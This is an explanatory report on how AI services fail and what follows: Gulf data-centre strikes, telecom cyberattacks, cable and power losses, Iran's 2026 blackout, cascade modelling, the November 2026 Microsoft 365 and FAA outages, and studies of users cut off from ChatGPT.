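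Counts of the affected services range from about a dozen to 140. Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) reports "around a dozen" core services in its text but at least 60 in its summary. Particle.news' *AWS Confirms Drone Strikes on UAE Data Centers* lists 25 services as interrupted and 34 as impaired, for a total of 59. AWS's log for the UAE now lists 140.

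These figures are compatible. The dozen seems to describe the first hours, when only one zone had failed, and the figures near 60 describe the period after the damage spread. The 140 includes every product that AWS has recorded as affected at any time, even mildly. Five of these have recovered, all of them worldwide services rather than regional ones. All the counts are of AWS's own products, such as a database or a type of server, not of the banks, shops and public offices that lost something.

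### What happened to AI services

AWS's lists for both regions include Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Anthropic and other companies, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own. In mid-November the log still showed both as disrupted. The strikes therefore disabled AI services for much longer than any of the ordinary outages at AI companies did. AWS has not published how many customers used these services in the Gulf or what they did afterwards.

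The strikes probably harmed AI services more by cutting off the data they use than by disabling their models. A chatbot whose model runs in the United States could still answer someone in Dubai. But a bank's AI assistant also needs the customer's balance, which may have been in a database in the damaged region. The model is easier to replace because its owner has copies elsewhere, but nobody can recreate records whose only copy was in Bahrain.

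Moving AI work to another country also requires spare AI chips there. In Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the head of an AWS partner company stresses how scarce capacity for running models is. The rest of AWS's network evidently had room for most of the work that left the Gulf, but replacing one of the world's largest AI sites at short notice would be much harder. Iran has named one such site, Stargate UAE, as a target. The campus, planned for Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

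### Cyberattacks on providers and telecom operators

Cyberattacks have already interrupted AI companies' services. OpenAI blamed intermittent ChatGPT outages in November 2023 on abnormal traffic that looked like an attempt to overload the service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek limited new registrations after what it called large-scale malicious attacks, but existing users could still sign in. Both disruptions were short, so to users they resembled ordinary outages.

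On 12 December 2023, a cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off calls, texts and mobile internet for its roughly 24 million mobile customers, more than half the country's population. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. He blamed a Russian military intelligence unit. Kyivstar began restoring service within a day or two and had all its services back by 20 December.

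The damage spread beyond phone calls. Air-raid sirens failed in parts of the Kyiv and Sumy regions, and some card terminals and cash machines lost their connection. In Lviv, workers had to switch off street lights by hand because the city controlled them over Kyivstar's network. People queued for SIM cards from rival operators, whose networks then came under strain. According to Vitiuk, the armed forces were largely unaffected because they did not depend on civilian operators.

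Since 2022, Ukrainian operators had let customers of a damaged network roam onto a rival's. This fallback was better suited to destroyed masts than to a destroyed core network, because the rival has to check each phone against the home operator's records. The attack had disabled the systems Kyivstar needed for that check.

An attack like this would cut users off from every AI provider at once, even if all the data centres kept running. Someone whose only connection was through Kyivstar would gain nothing from a second AI subscription, but could get back online with a SIM card from another operator.

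Attackers who got deep into an AI company's systems could make its answers worse instead of shutting the service down. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to track down accidental faults that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, so deliberate sabotage might also go unnoticed for a long time.

### Damaged cables and lost power

Ships' anchors and fishing gear cause most damage to undersea cables, which have some 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. It is often hard to prove that a break was deliberate, but the effects are the same as those of an accident and depend mainly on how many other cables a country has. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the main island relied on limited satellite links for about five weeks. When several cables failed in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic and warned customers of delays.

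Running many cables through one place can create a larger risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026, that route and the Strait of Hormuz were both in conflict zones. The internet analyst Doug Madory called the closure of both "a globally disruptive event" and knew of no precedent. War also keeps repair ships away. Repairs to cables that broke in the Red Sea in early 2024 took months, partly because of the conflict in Yemen.

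Text conversations with AI should survive a cable shortage better than many other uses of the internet. A 300-word answer is about two kilobytes of text, and even with the surrounding data it is much smaller than the several hundred kilobytes that high-definition video uses every second. An extra tenth of a second of delay hardly matters if the model takes several seconds to answer. A country with a few working satellite links could therefore keep a lot of text-based AI running if it limited video. But AI agents that exchange large files would work less well, and a country that has lost all its outside links can reach only the models running inside its borders.

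A power failure usually affects users before it affects the provider, because large data centres have generators and stored fuel, while home routers and mobile masts soon stop. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and grid repeatedly since October 2022, and Ukrainian mobile operators have responded by adding batteries and generators to their masts. But generators need fuel deliveries, and the attack that cut the power may also have blocked the roads. Generators can also fail for reasons that planners did not expect, as happened in the UAE when firefighters had to turn them off.

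### Iran's blackout of 2026

On 8 January 2026, the twelfth day of protests, the Iranian government cut off internet and telephone service across the country. It eased the blackout on 28 January, but most users could reach only approved websites. When the war began a month later, connectivity fell to 4% of its normal level and then to about 1%, where it stayed throughout March. The blackout was the longest nationwide internet shutdown on record. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered an end to it on 25 May, and a slow, restricted service returned.

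In the first days of the war, some observers attributed the collapse to air strikes and cyberattacks. These may have contributed, but the government clearly kept most people offline later. By April it was restoring access to favoured groups, which shows that the network could serve at least some people.

Iran's internet blackout made foreign AI services unreachable without any damage to the data centres that ran them. It is probably the closest case so far to a whole country losing AI services for weeks. But the effect of losing AI alone is hard to isolate, because people lost access to shopping, news and messages at the same time. It is also unclear how much Iranians had relied on AI before. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Iran, so people there already had to disguise their location to use them.

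There is some evidence of how people tried to get back online:

- Some used Starlink, a satellite internet service that Iran bans. The US government had smuggled in thousands of terminals. Iran jammed the signals, with estimated data losses of 30% overall and up to 80% in some areas, and security forces went from door to door seizing dishes. The authorities claimed in January to have cut off 40,000 connections.
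- Others connected through volunteers abroad. By February, about 400,000 Iranians outside the country had used the anti-censorship tool Psiphon to share their connections with people inside.
- Iran's domestic network was supposed to keep local services running without the global internet. The government disconnected that as well in early January, so even websites hosted inside Iran were out of reach for a time.

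This evidence describes connections, not what people did without them. Economic figures suggest that many went without online services. Online sales fell by 80%, and the communications minister put the cost to the economy at $35.7 million a day. An April estimate that included indirect losses was about twice as high. These figures don't show what students did without chatbots or whether translators went back to dictionaries.

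### Are data centres lawful targets?

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, has no special category for data centres. Under the general test described in Schmitt (2026), *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. This test appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran and the United States have not ratified that treaty, but most states and lawyers regard the test as customary law, which binds everyone.

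Iran has given several reasons for its attacks. In March, its Fars news agency reported that Iran had hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role" of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, according to Kahn. The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military, Haranas reports. Before the April strike, the Guards threatened companies they linked to the assassination of Iranian officials, according to IBTimes India (2026). They said the strike they claimed in July was retaliation for US attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction.

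Only the argument about military support could satisfy the legal test. A civilian building does not become a military objective because the attacker is retaliating or because the building's owner carries out a contract somewhere else. If the translation is accurate, the Fars statement weakens Iran's case. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before they strike, so they may not bomb a building to find out what it does.

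The evidence for the claim of military support is mixed. The US military uses AWS, and Kahn cites reports that it used Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and for identifying targets during the war with Iran. But the test applies to the particular building. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not known whether the strikes affected any US military computing. AWS has separate regions inside the United States for classified government work, so the most sensitive systems are less likely to have been in Bahrain. An armed force might still use a nearby commercial site for other purposes.

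The requirement of a definite advantage raises a problem specific to cloud computing. If an armed force can move its work to another country within minutes, destroying one site may gain the attacker very little. A hospital that must keep its data in the country cannot move so easily, so the same strike could be very harmful to civilians. But even a short interruption could give the attacker a real advantage during a battle.

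Even when a data centre is a military objective, attacking it is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. The rule covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects, and many lawyers would exclude inconvenience, such as a day without a taxi app. Deleted data is harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not regard data as an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that essential civilian data deserves protection, since deleting medical or tax records can hurt people more than destroying a building. The permanent data losses in Bahrain give this disagreement much more practical importance. Whether Iran had any right to use force in Bahrain or the UAE is a separate legal question.

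Defenders must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from civilians and protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about the location and protection of data centres may determine the danger to civilians once a war starts. A government could, for instance, keep military work out of the buildings that serve banks and hospitals, but it would have to give up some of the low cost and spare capacity that make commercial clouds attractive to armed forces. Companies also have reason to care, because their legal risks in conflict zones range from becoming a target to liability, as O'Grady (2026) notes in *In the Line of Fire*.

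The Gulf strikes are no longer an isolated case, as Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications they offered. Some governments are seeking physical as well as legal protection. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

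## How the loss of one service spreads to others

A service that has not been attacked and has no fault of its own can still fail because another service it depends on has failed. This is called a cascade. In a common-cause failure, the same cause directly affects several systems. Large outages often combine the two.

### Common causes and cascades

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to a security product caused one of the largest common-cause failures in the history of computing. The American company CrowdStrike had sent the update to Falcon Sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The update referred to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have touched. This crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in airlines, banks and hospitals, and they could not restart properly. CrowdStrike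 withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the machines could not start up to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

The network of Optus, an Australian telecom operator, went down for about 12 hours on 8 November 2023. The outage spread to other services, disrupting hospitals, trains and card payments, and some landline calls to the emergency number failed. Shops' card terminals still worked but could not reach the banks.

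The difference affects both repair and prevention. The terminals worked again once Optus restored its service, but repairing an airport's computers in 2024 did not fix a hospital's. A hospital can guard against a common-cause failure by running some of its computers on different software. Different software would not have helped during the Optus outage, when a hospital needed another way to make calls.

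One event can also start both kinds of failure. The CrowdStrike update disrupted many airlines, and most recovered quickly. Delta had aircraft and pilots, but its software for assigning crews to flights fell so far behind that the airline cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, affecting 1.3 million passengers.

### How AI and infrastructure depend on each other

AI data centres need electricity, telecommunications and often water for cooling. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is in turn becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications networks. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, infrastructure operators' uses of AI range from dashboards that supplement industrial control systems to real-time management of electrical load.

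At the moment, AI data centres probably depend on the power grid much more than the grid depends on AI. A data centre that loses power stops when its batteries and fuel run out. A grid operator that loses an AI dashboard still has its underlying control system, and engineers balanced supply and demand for about a century without AI. The risk is greater where AI makes adjustments itself and nobody on shift has recently made them manually. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

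Data centres can also disturb a grid that uses no AI. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused dozens of data centres to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. This protected the data centres but removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, and operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the system stable.

Services can also fail together because they share a supplier. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, a power company and a water company that rely on one provider's model could lose it at the same time, just when each needs the other to be working normally.

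### A model of how losses spread

The inoperability input-output model estimates how far a loss will travel. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang published it in 2001, adapting the economist Wassily Leontief's account of how industries supply one another. It consists of one equation:

q = Aq + c

Here q is a list of each sector's final loss, where 0 means that the sector works normally and 1 means that it has stopped. The list c contains the losses that the original event causes directly. A is a table of weights, where aᵢⱼ is the share of output that sector i would lose if sector j stopped completely. Each sector's final loss is therefore its direct loss plus whatever it loses because other sectors have failed.

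Suppose there are only two sectors, AI services and an electricity grid. The weights are invented: AI services depend on the grid with a weight of 0.9, and the grid depends on AI services with a weight of 0.1. An attack on data centres then removes half the capacity of AI services and leaves the grid untouched:

q(AI) = 0.9 × q(grid) + 0.5

q(grid) = 0.1 × q(AI)

Substituting the second line into the first gives q(AI) = 0.09 × q(AI) + 0.5, so q(AI) = 0.5 / 0.91 = 0.549. AI services therefore lose about 55% of their capacity instead of 50%, and the grid's loss is a tenth of theirs, about 5.5%.

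The additional loss arises because AI services and the grid depend on each other. When AI services lose half their capacity, the grid loses 5%. The weakened grid reduces AI services by another 4.5%, which reduces the grid by another 0.45%, and so on, with each loss smaller than the last. With many sectors, a computer adds up all these rounds at once by calculating q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

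Sectors that never use AI can also lose output. In this example, a water company that depends only on the grid, with a weight of 0.8, would lose about 4.4% of its output.

If the attack had removed half of the grid's capacity instead, the grid would have lost about 55% and AI services about 49%. With these weights, then, a power failure is a disaster for both sectors, while an AI failure mostly hurts AI. That changes as the grid comes to rely more on AI:

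| Weight of AI services for the grid | Final loss of AI services | Final loss of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 45% |

Raising the weight fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplies the grid's loss by more than eight. At a weight of about 0.56, AI services stop completely.

The accuracy of these results depends on the weights, which are hard to measure. Analysts usually derive them from records of what industries buy from one another, but spending is a poor guide to dependence. For example, a hospital may pay very little for the sign-in system that every doctor needs to open a patient's file.

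The weights are also fixed, so doubling the shock always doubles the damage. Real systems often absorb a small shock with spare capacity but fail suddenly under a slightly larger one. Dependence grows the longer an outage lasts.

The basic model leaves out stocks, such as batteries, fuel or water in a tank. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. For a data centre with two days of fuel, the true weight of the grid is close to zero for the first two days of an outage and close to one after that. Later versions add stocks and recovery over time, but they need data that companies rarely publish.

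The model also does not account for improvisation. Grid operators who lose a forecasting tool might start from yesterday's forecast and telephone the power stations, so the real loss could be well below 5.5%. Improvisation can also spread the disruption, as when Kyivstar's customers strained rival networks. The model is therefore more useful for deciding which dependence to reduce first than for predicting what will happen on a given day.

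### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a package of office services that includes email, the meeting and messaging program Teams, and the AI assistant Copilot. Many customers began to lose access to it at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November 2026. The disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on Saturday, after clearing the email backlog.

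Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in Windows that had not shown itself before. The defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, used on its network gateways. These servers receive and route users' connections, and the defect made them stop responding under heavy load.

Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, blamed the outage on "lock contention". A software lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. If too many tasks need the same lock, the server spends its time managing the queue. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, so the queue can become longer on a more powerful machine.

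According to Greenbaum's *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (2026), an earlier fix to the gateways introduced the defect. It did not appear at normal loads or on the weaker machines used in testing, which helps explain why testing missed it. The defect stayed hidden long enough to reach gateways around the world. Greenbaum says it was hidden for several weeks, while Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes the bug as months old.

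At 16:20 UTC, planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, Teams traffic had shifted to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak, since it was late morning in New York. Microsoft says the gateways could normally have handled all three at once.

In an invented example of such a combination, ten groups of servers share 1,000 units of traffic, and the defect disables any group that has to carry more than 125. Maintenance removes one group, Teams adds 50 units, and the morning peak raises the total by a tenth, to 1,155. Each of the nine remaining groups must then carry about 128 units. If any one of the three conditions had been absent, each group's load would have stayed below 125.

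Automatic rerouting then spread the failure. When servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to those that still worked. In the example, losing one group raises the load on each of the other eight to 144 units, so they fail too. Rerouting normally keeps users from noticing that a server has gone down, but it works only if the remaining servers can carry the extra traffic, and here they all had the same defect.

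In this example, turning away 3% of requests at the start, which engineers call load shedding, would have kept all nine groups running. After the first group failed, the system would have had to turn away more than 13%. Restarting is also difficult, because all the traffic would overload the first group to return unless engineers held most of it back.

When the gateways failed, services that depended on them failed too. Microsoft lists 14 affected services, including email, Teams, Copilot, two file-storage services, the security product Defender and a printing service. Teams had become more exposed to the fault because its traffic had moved to the email gateways.

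Copilot is the most relevant case for AI. Microsoft's explanation concerns the gateways, not the models, so customers lost an AI assistant because of a fault in the email system. A company with a backup AI model might still have had no access to the messages and files its assistant worked with.

*Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) also describes concern about whether critical security alerts reached customers during the outage. Without those alerts, an attacker might have had more time that day before anyone noticed. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that delayed email was not lost, but still advises people to check that important messages arrived.

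A model with fixed weights would not have captured most of this, because the gateways handled rising traffic until it reached the level at which the defect disabled them, and then nearly everything failed. A safer design might have put Teams and email on separate gateways that could not overload one another, though this would have required more idle servers.

### The other failures of November 2026

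On Friday 13 November, before Microsoft declared its incident over, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the stop lasted about five hours. The following week, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, as did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. Apple and United Airlines also had failures that month. The failures set off some panic buying and much speculation about a cyberattack, but Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain there had not been one.

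According to another explanation that soon spread, AI models were finding security flaws in software faster than before, so organisations were hurrying to install fixes before attackers could use the flaws, and some of those fixes broke the systems they were supposed to protect.

| Failure | Explanation | Did anyone blame hurried patches? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | A latent defect exposed by heavy load | Microsoft did not |
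| FAA, 13 November | A newly installed router | The FAA did not |
| Bank of America | Security patching prompted by AI | Yes, its chief executive |
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank's account contradicts the patch story | Yes, a senator's office blamed them for the "banking outages" |
| Wells Fargo | None specific to this bank | Only as one of the affected banks |
| NSA | The agency's account contradicts the patch story | Yes, the same senator's office |

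The best evidence for the explanation comes from Bank of America. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time security patching related to AI had caused recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). In October the bank disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Moynihan is a named source speaking about his own company, though a chief executive may prefer to blame urgent defensive work rather than ordinary carelessness.

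The evidence that botched patches caused the failures is weaker for the other banks and the NSA. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked such patches to the NSA failure and the "banking outages". The Washington Sun had reported that bank chief executives and the NSA told Congress the same thing. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that the Sun's report relied on three anonymous sources, and rated the claim misleading because it conflicted with official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. Crosscheck published its verdict six days before Moynihan's remarks, so the verdict is weaker evidence about Bank of America.

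Nothing the FAA has said supports the patch story. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. Three days later, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026), the agency said that a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed its network, and it stopped installing new ones. *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated news summary, attributes the failure to an incompatibility between two router models and reports that 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic became unstable. If so, one small site disrupted most of the country's air traffic control. A similar disruption that did not involve AI occurred in January 2023, when an accidentally deleted file led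 the FAA to halt departures for about 90 minutes.

Hurried patches probably caused some of the bank failures and possibly the one at the NSA, but not the two largest failures of the month. John Herrman called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence" in New York magazine, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), but he also expected such outages to become routine.

Simple arithmetic shows why he may be right. If each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious outage, an organisation that installs ten patches a month has a 1% chance of an outage that month, and one that installs 300 has a 26% chance. If staff at the second organisation test less carefully and the risk per patch doubles, its chance rises to 45%. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot always test every update fully, because there are so many and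 attackers can exploit known flaws while the testing goes on. He hopes that the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

CrowdStrike's 2024 failure also came from defensive software released too quickly. A single faulty file reached millions of computers within minutes, so companies using a different security product were safe. Hurried patching instead puts many organisations under the same pressure, and they can break their own systems in different ways and on different days. Buying from another supplier offers less protection against this, because AI can find flaws in that supplier's software too.

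Releasing an update to a few computers first would have limited the damage in 2024. It also helps with hurried patches, but it leaves the remaining computers open to attack for longer. This precaution might not have caught Microsoft's defect, which had already run in many places and caused trouble only when the load was high enough.

### The Carnegie argument, tested against these failures

In the Carnegie paper, published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue that the United States is building AI into critical infrastructure faster than it is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. They think the stakes are higher now. They write that a failed AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed AI control system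 at a utility might cut off power or water.

They want governments and companies to immediately apply established methods for introducing risky technology, because changing course could become very difficult or too expensive once AI is deeply embedded and the workers it replaced have gone. They also see the current investment boom as an opportunity, because it provides enough money and motivation to pay for resilience.

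The November failures support only part of this argument. They show how much can depend on one obscure component, such as an email gateway or a router at a remote site, but they are not evidence that AI models running infrastructure already fail often, since none of the explanations given for them involves such a failure. AI contributed, if at all, by finding flaws that people then rushed to fix. The paper's contrast between banks and utilities seems too sharp, since a failure that stops people from paying for food can do far more harm than a false fraud alert.

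The claim about timing has better support. The FAA's network failed while the agency was replacing old equipment, which suggests that modernising a system everyone already depends on is itself dangerous. Repairing Microsoft's gateways will also be slow. According to 365Fanatic, the company's planned improvements run into 2027, and some have no date. Microsoft controls both Windows and the email service, but a water company that had built another firm's AI model into its pumping system would have much less control over the repairs.

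In *From Code to Concrete*, a separate article, the paper's co-author Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible. Mapping which systems depend on which could have shown Microsoft's customers that Copilot and Defender might fail along with email, but it would not have revealed the hidden defect. Hardening against attack would have made little difference in November, though it could matter a great deal in a war like the one in the Gulf.

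Stress tests would probably have helped most. Microsoft's defect appeared under heavy load on powerful servers, so a test on similar hardware, with peak traffic and some servers switched off, would have had a good chance of finding it. The FAA could have tested the two router models together in a laboratory before installing one on a live network. But realistic tests take time and expensive equipment, which a bank with hundreds of urgent patches may not have.

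The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the US government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, share more information with companies and fund security research. The designation alone would not do much, since finance, transport and information technology have had it for years and all had failures in November. Sharing information could be more useful if it included the suppliers that AI companies have in common.

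*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations for protecting operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security, alongside better basic defences and more use of AI to protect industrial systems. Using AI this way will uncover more flaws, but a power station often cannot install a patch until its next maintenance shutdown. Operators will therefore need ways to isolate vulnerable equipment and keep it running safely until they have tested the fix.

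## What people do when their AI assistant disappears

The damage from a failed AI service also depends on what its users do next. If a programmer writes the code herself, her customers may notice nothing, but if she waits for the service to return, they have to wait too. Researchers have learned most about this from natural experiments, in which an outside event cuts off some people's access to an AI service but not others'.

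### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored access four weeks later. ChatGPT was only four months old, but many programmers already used it. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, timestamps nearly everything they do, so economists could look for the effect day by day. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

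Effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the comparison countries)

For example, if output fell by 4% in Italy and rose by 2% in France over the same days, the estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. Subtracting France's change removes the effect of anything that affected both countries alike, such as Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results within three weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. This figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program made available for download) by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

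The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It found no significant overall effect, although Italian users closed fewer reported bugs and other issues. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for longer and found a loss.

| Study | Users | Compared with | Time covered after the ban began | Main result |
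|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Five working days | Releases halved for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No overall fall; less experienced users produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks, four of them after access returned | Output down 6.4% during the ban; novices down 15.2% |

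The findings of the two larger studies differ most on beginners. In the 2024 paper, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners code with errors they could not spot, though it may simply have distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, suffered most and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant loss.

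The studies' different lengths don't fully explain their disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues found one of their clearest falls, about 8%, in the first week, which includes the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did any productive work on a given day, which would miss a developer's drop from ten changes a day to two. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much work users did, which would capture it. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's results were broadly similar when they, too, counted the amount of work, so the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

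The 6.4% fall is also an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the Italian developers used it and the rest lost nothing, users lost about 6.4 / 0.33 = 19% of their output. That is a substantial loss, though far from a standstill, and AI could do much less programming then than it can now.

### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) compared trading in US shares during and outside eight large ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, with an average of about two hours. Trading volume fell significantly during them, but two articles from the economists' university give different figures. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for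 AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%.

Trading did not begin to fall until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. If investors had been using ChatGPT to place orders, trading would have dropped at once, so they were more likely using it to digest information. The fall was also larger for companies that had just published news. Surges in use might have caused some of the outages, but they are unlikely to explain the decline, since trading is probably heavy on days when many people consult ChatGPT about the markets.

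Most later studies found that investors responded to the outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) reports that trading by private investors fell by 5.6%. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), private investors normally traded in line with the sentiment an AI would find in company news, but stopped during outages. Cheng and colleagues found that professional investors responded more than private ones. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that share prices absorbed information more slowly while ChatGPT was down.

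When trading drops during a two-hour outage, investors may only be delaying their trades. An investor who couldn't get a summary of an earnings report at eleven could read the report over lunch or wait until the service came back. For most investors, the outage was probably an inconvenience.

### Waiting, switching, evading and doing the work

Heavy users often seem to wait for the assistant to return, which is the easiest response. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up AI for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior programmer and an English teacher. Several put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

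These people had volunteered and knew when they would get their AI back, so it made sense to postpone work. In a real outage, nobody knows whether the service will return in ten minutes or next week, so some people will start doing the work by hand sooner, and others will keep checking whether the service is back.

There is less evidence on coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks. The closest comes from the research organisation METR (2026), which paid experienced programmers to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 earlier, which may have made programmers less willing to work without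 AI.

METR estimated that AI cut the time for a task by 18% among programmers from its earlier study and by 4% among new recruits, though either result could have been due to chance. But the programmers had left out of the study the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and those tasks would probably be the first to stop in a long outage.

Someone who types questions into a chatbot can quickly switch to another provider. One of the Korean participants usually moved from ChatGPT to Grok when she wanted another view, and preferred this to asking a person. Cheng told Lee that he thinks fears of one outage shutting down the market are unwarranted because large financial institutions have several AI tools. This holds only if the tools fail separately, and in September 2026 they failed at the same time.

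It is unclear how many users in Italy switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were available there, while Bonabi and colleagues say that no rival chatbot was. Bonabi and colleagues seem to be right about those two products, since Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude in 2024. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in those written in other languages. The difference could be explained by some users switching to Copilot or by chance.

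People can get around the loss of an AI service only if it has been blocked but still runs elsewhere. After Italy's ban on ChatGPT, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. On Google's 0 to 100 scale of relative popularity, they were 52 points higher than they would otherwise have been. The number of people using bridges, the harder-to-block entrances to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9% that week. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so evasion may have been easier at home. Because people could evade the ban, the Italian studies probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. A VPN would not have helped on 3 September 2026, when the services themselves were down.

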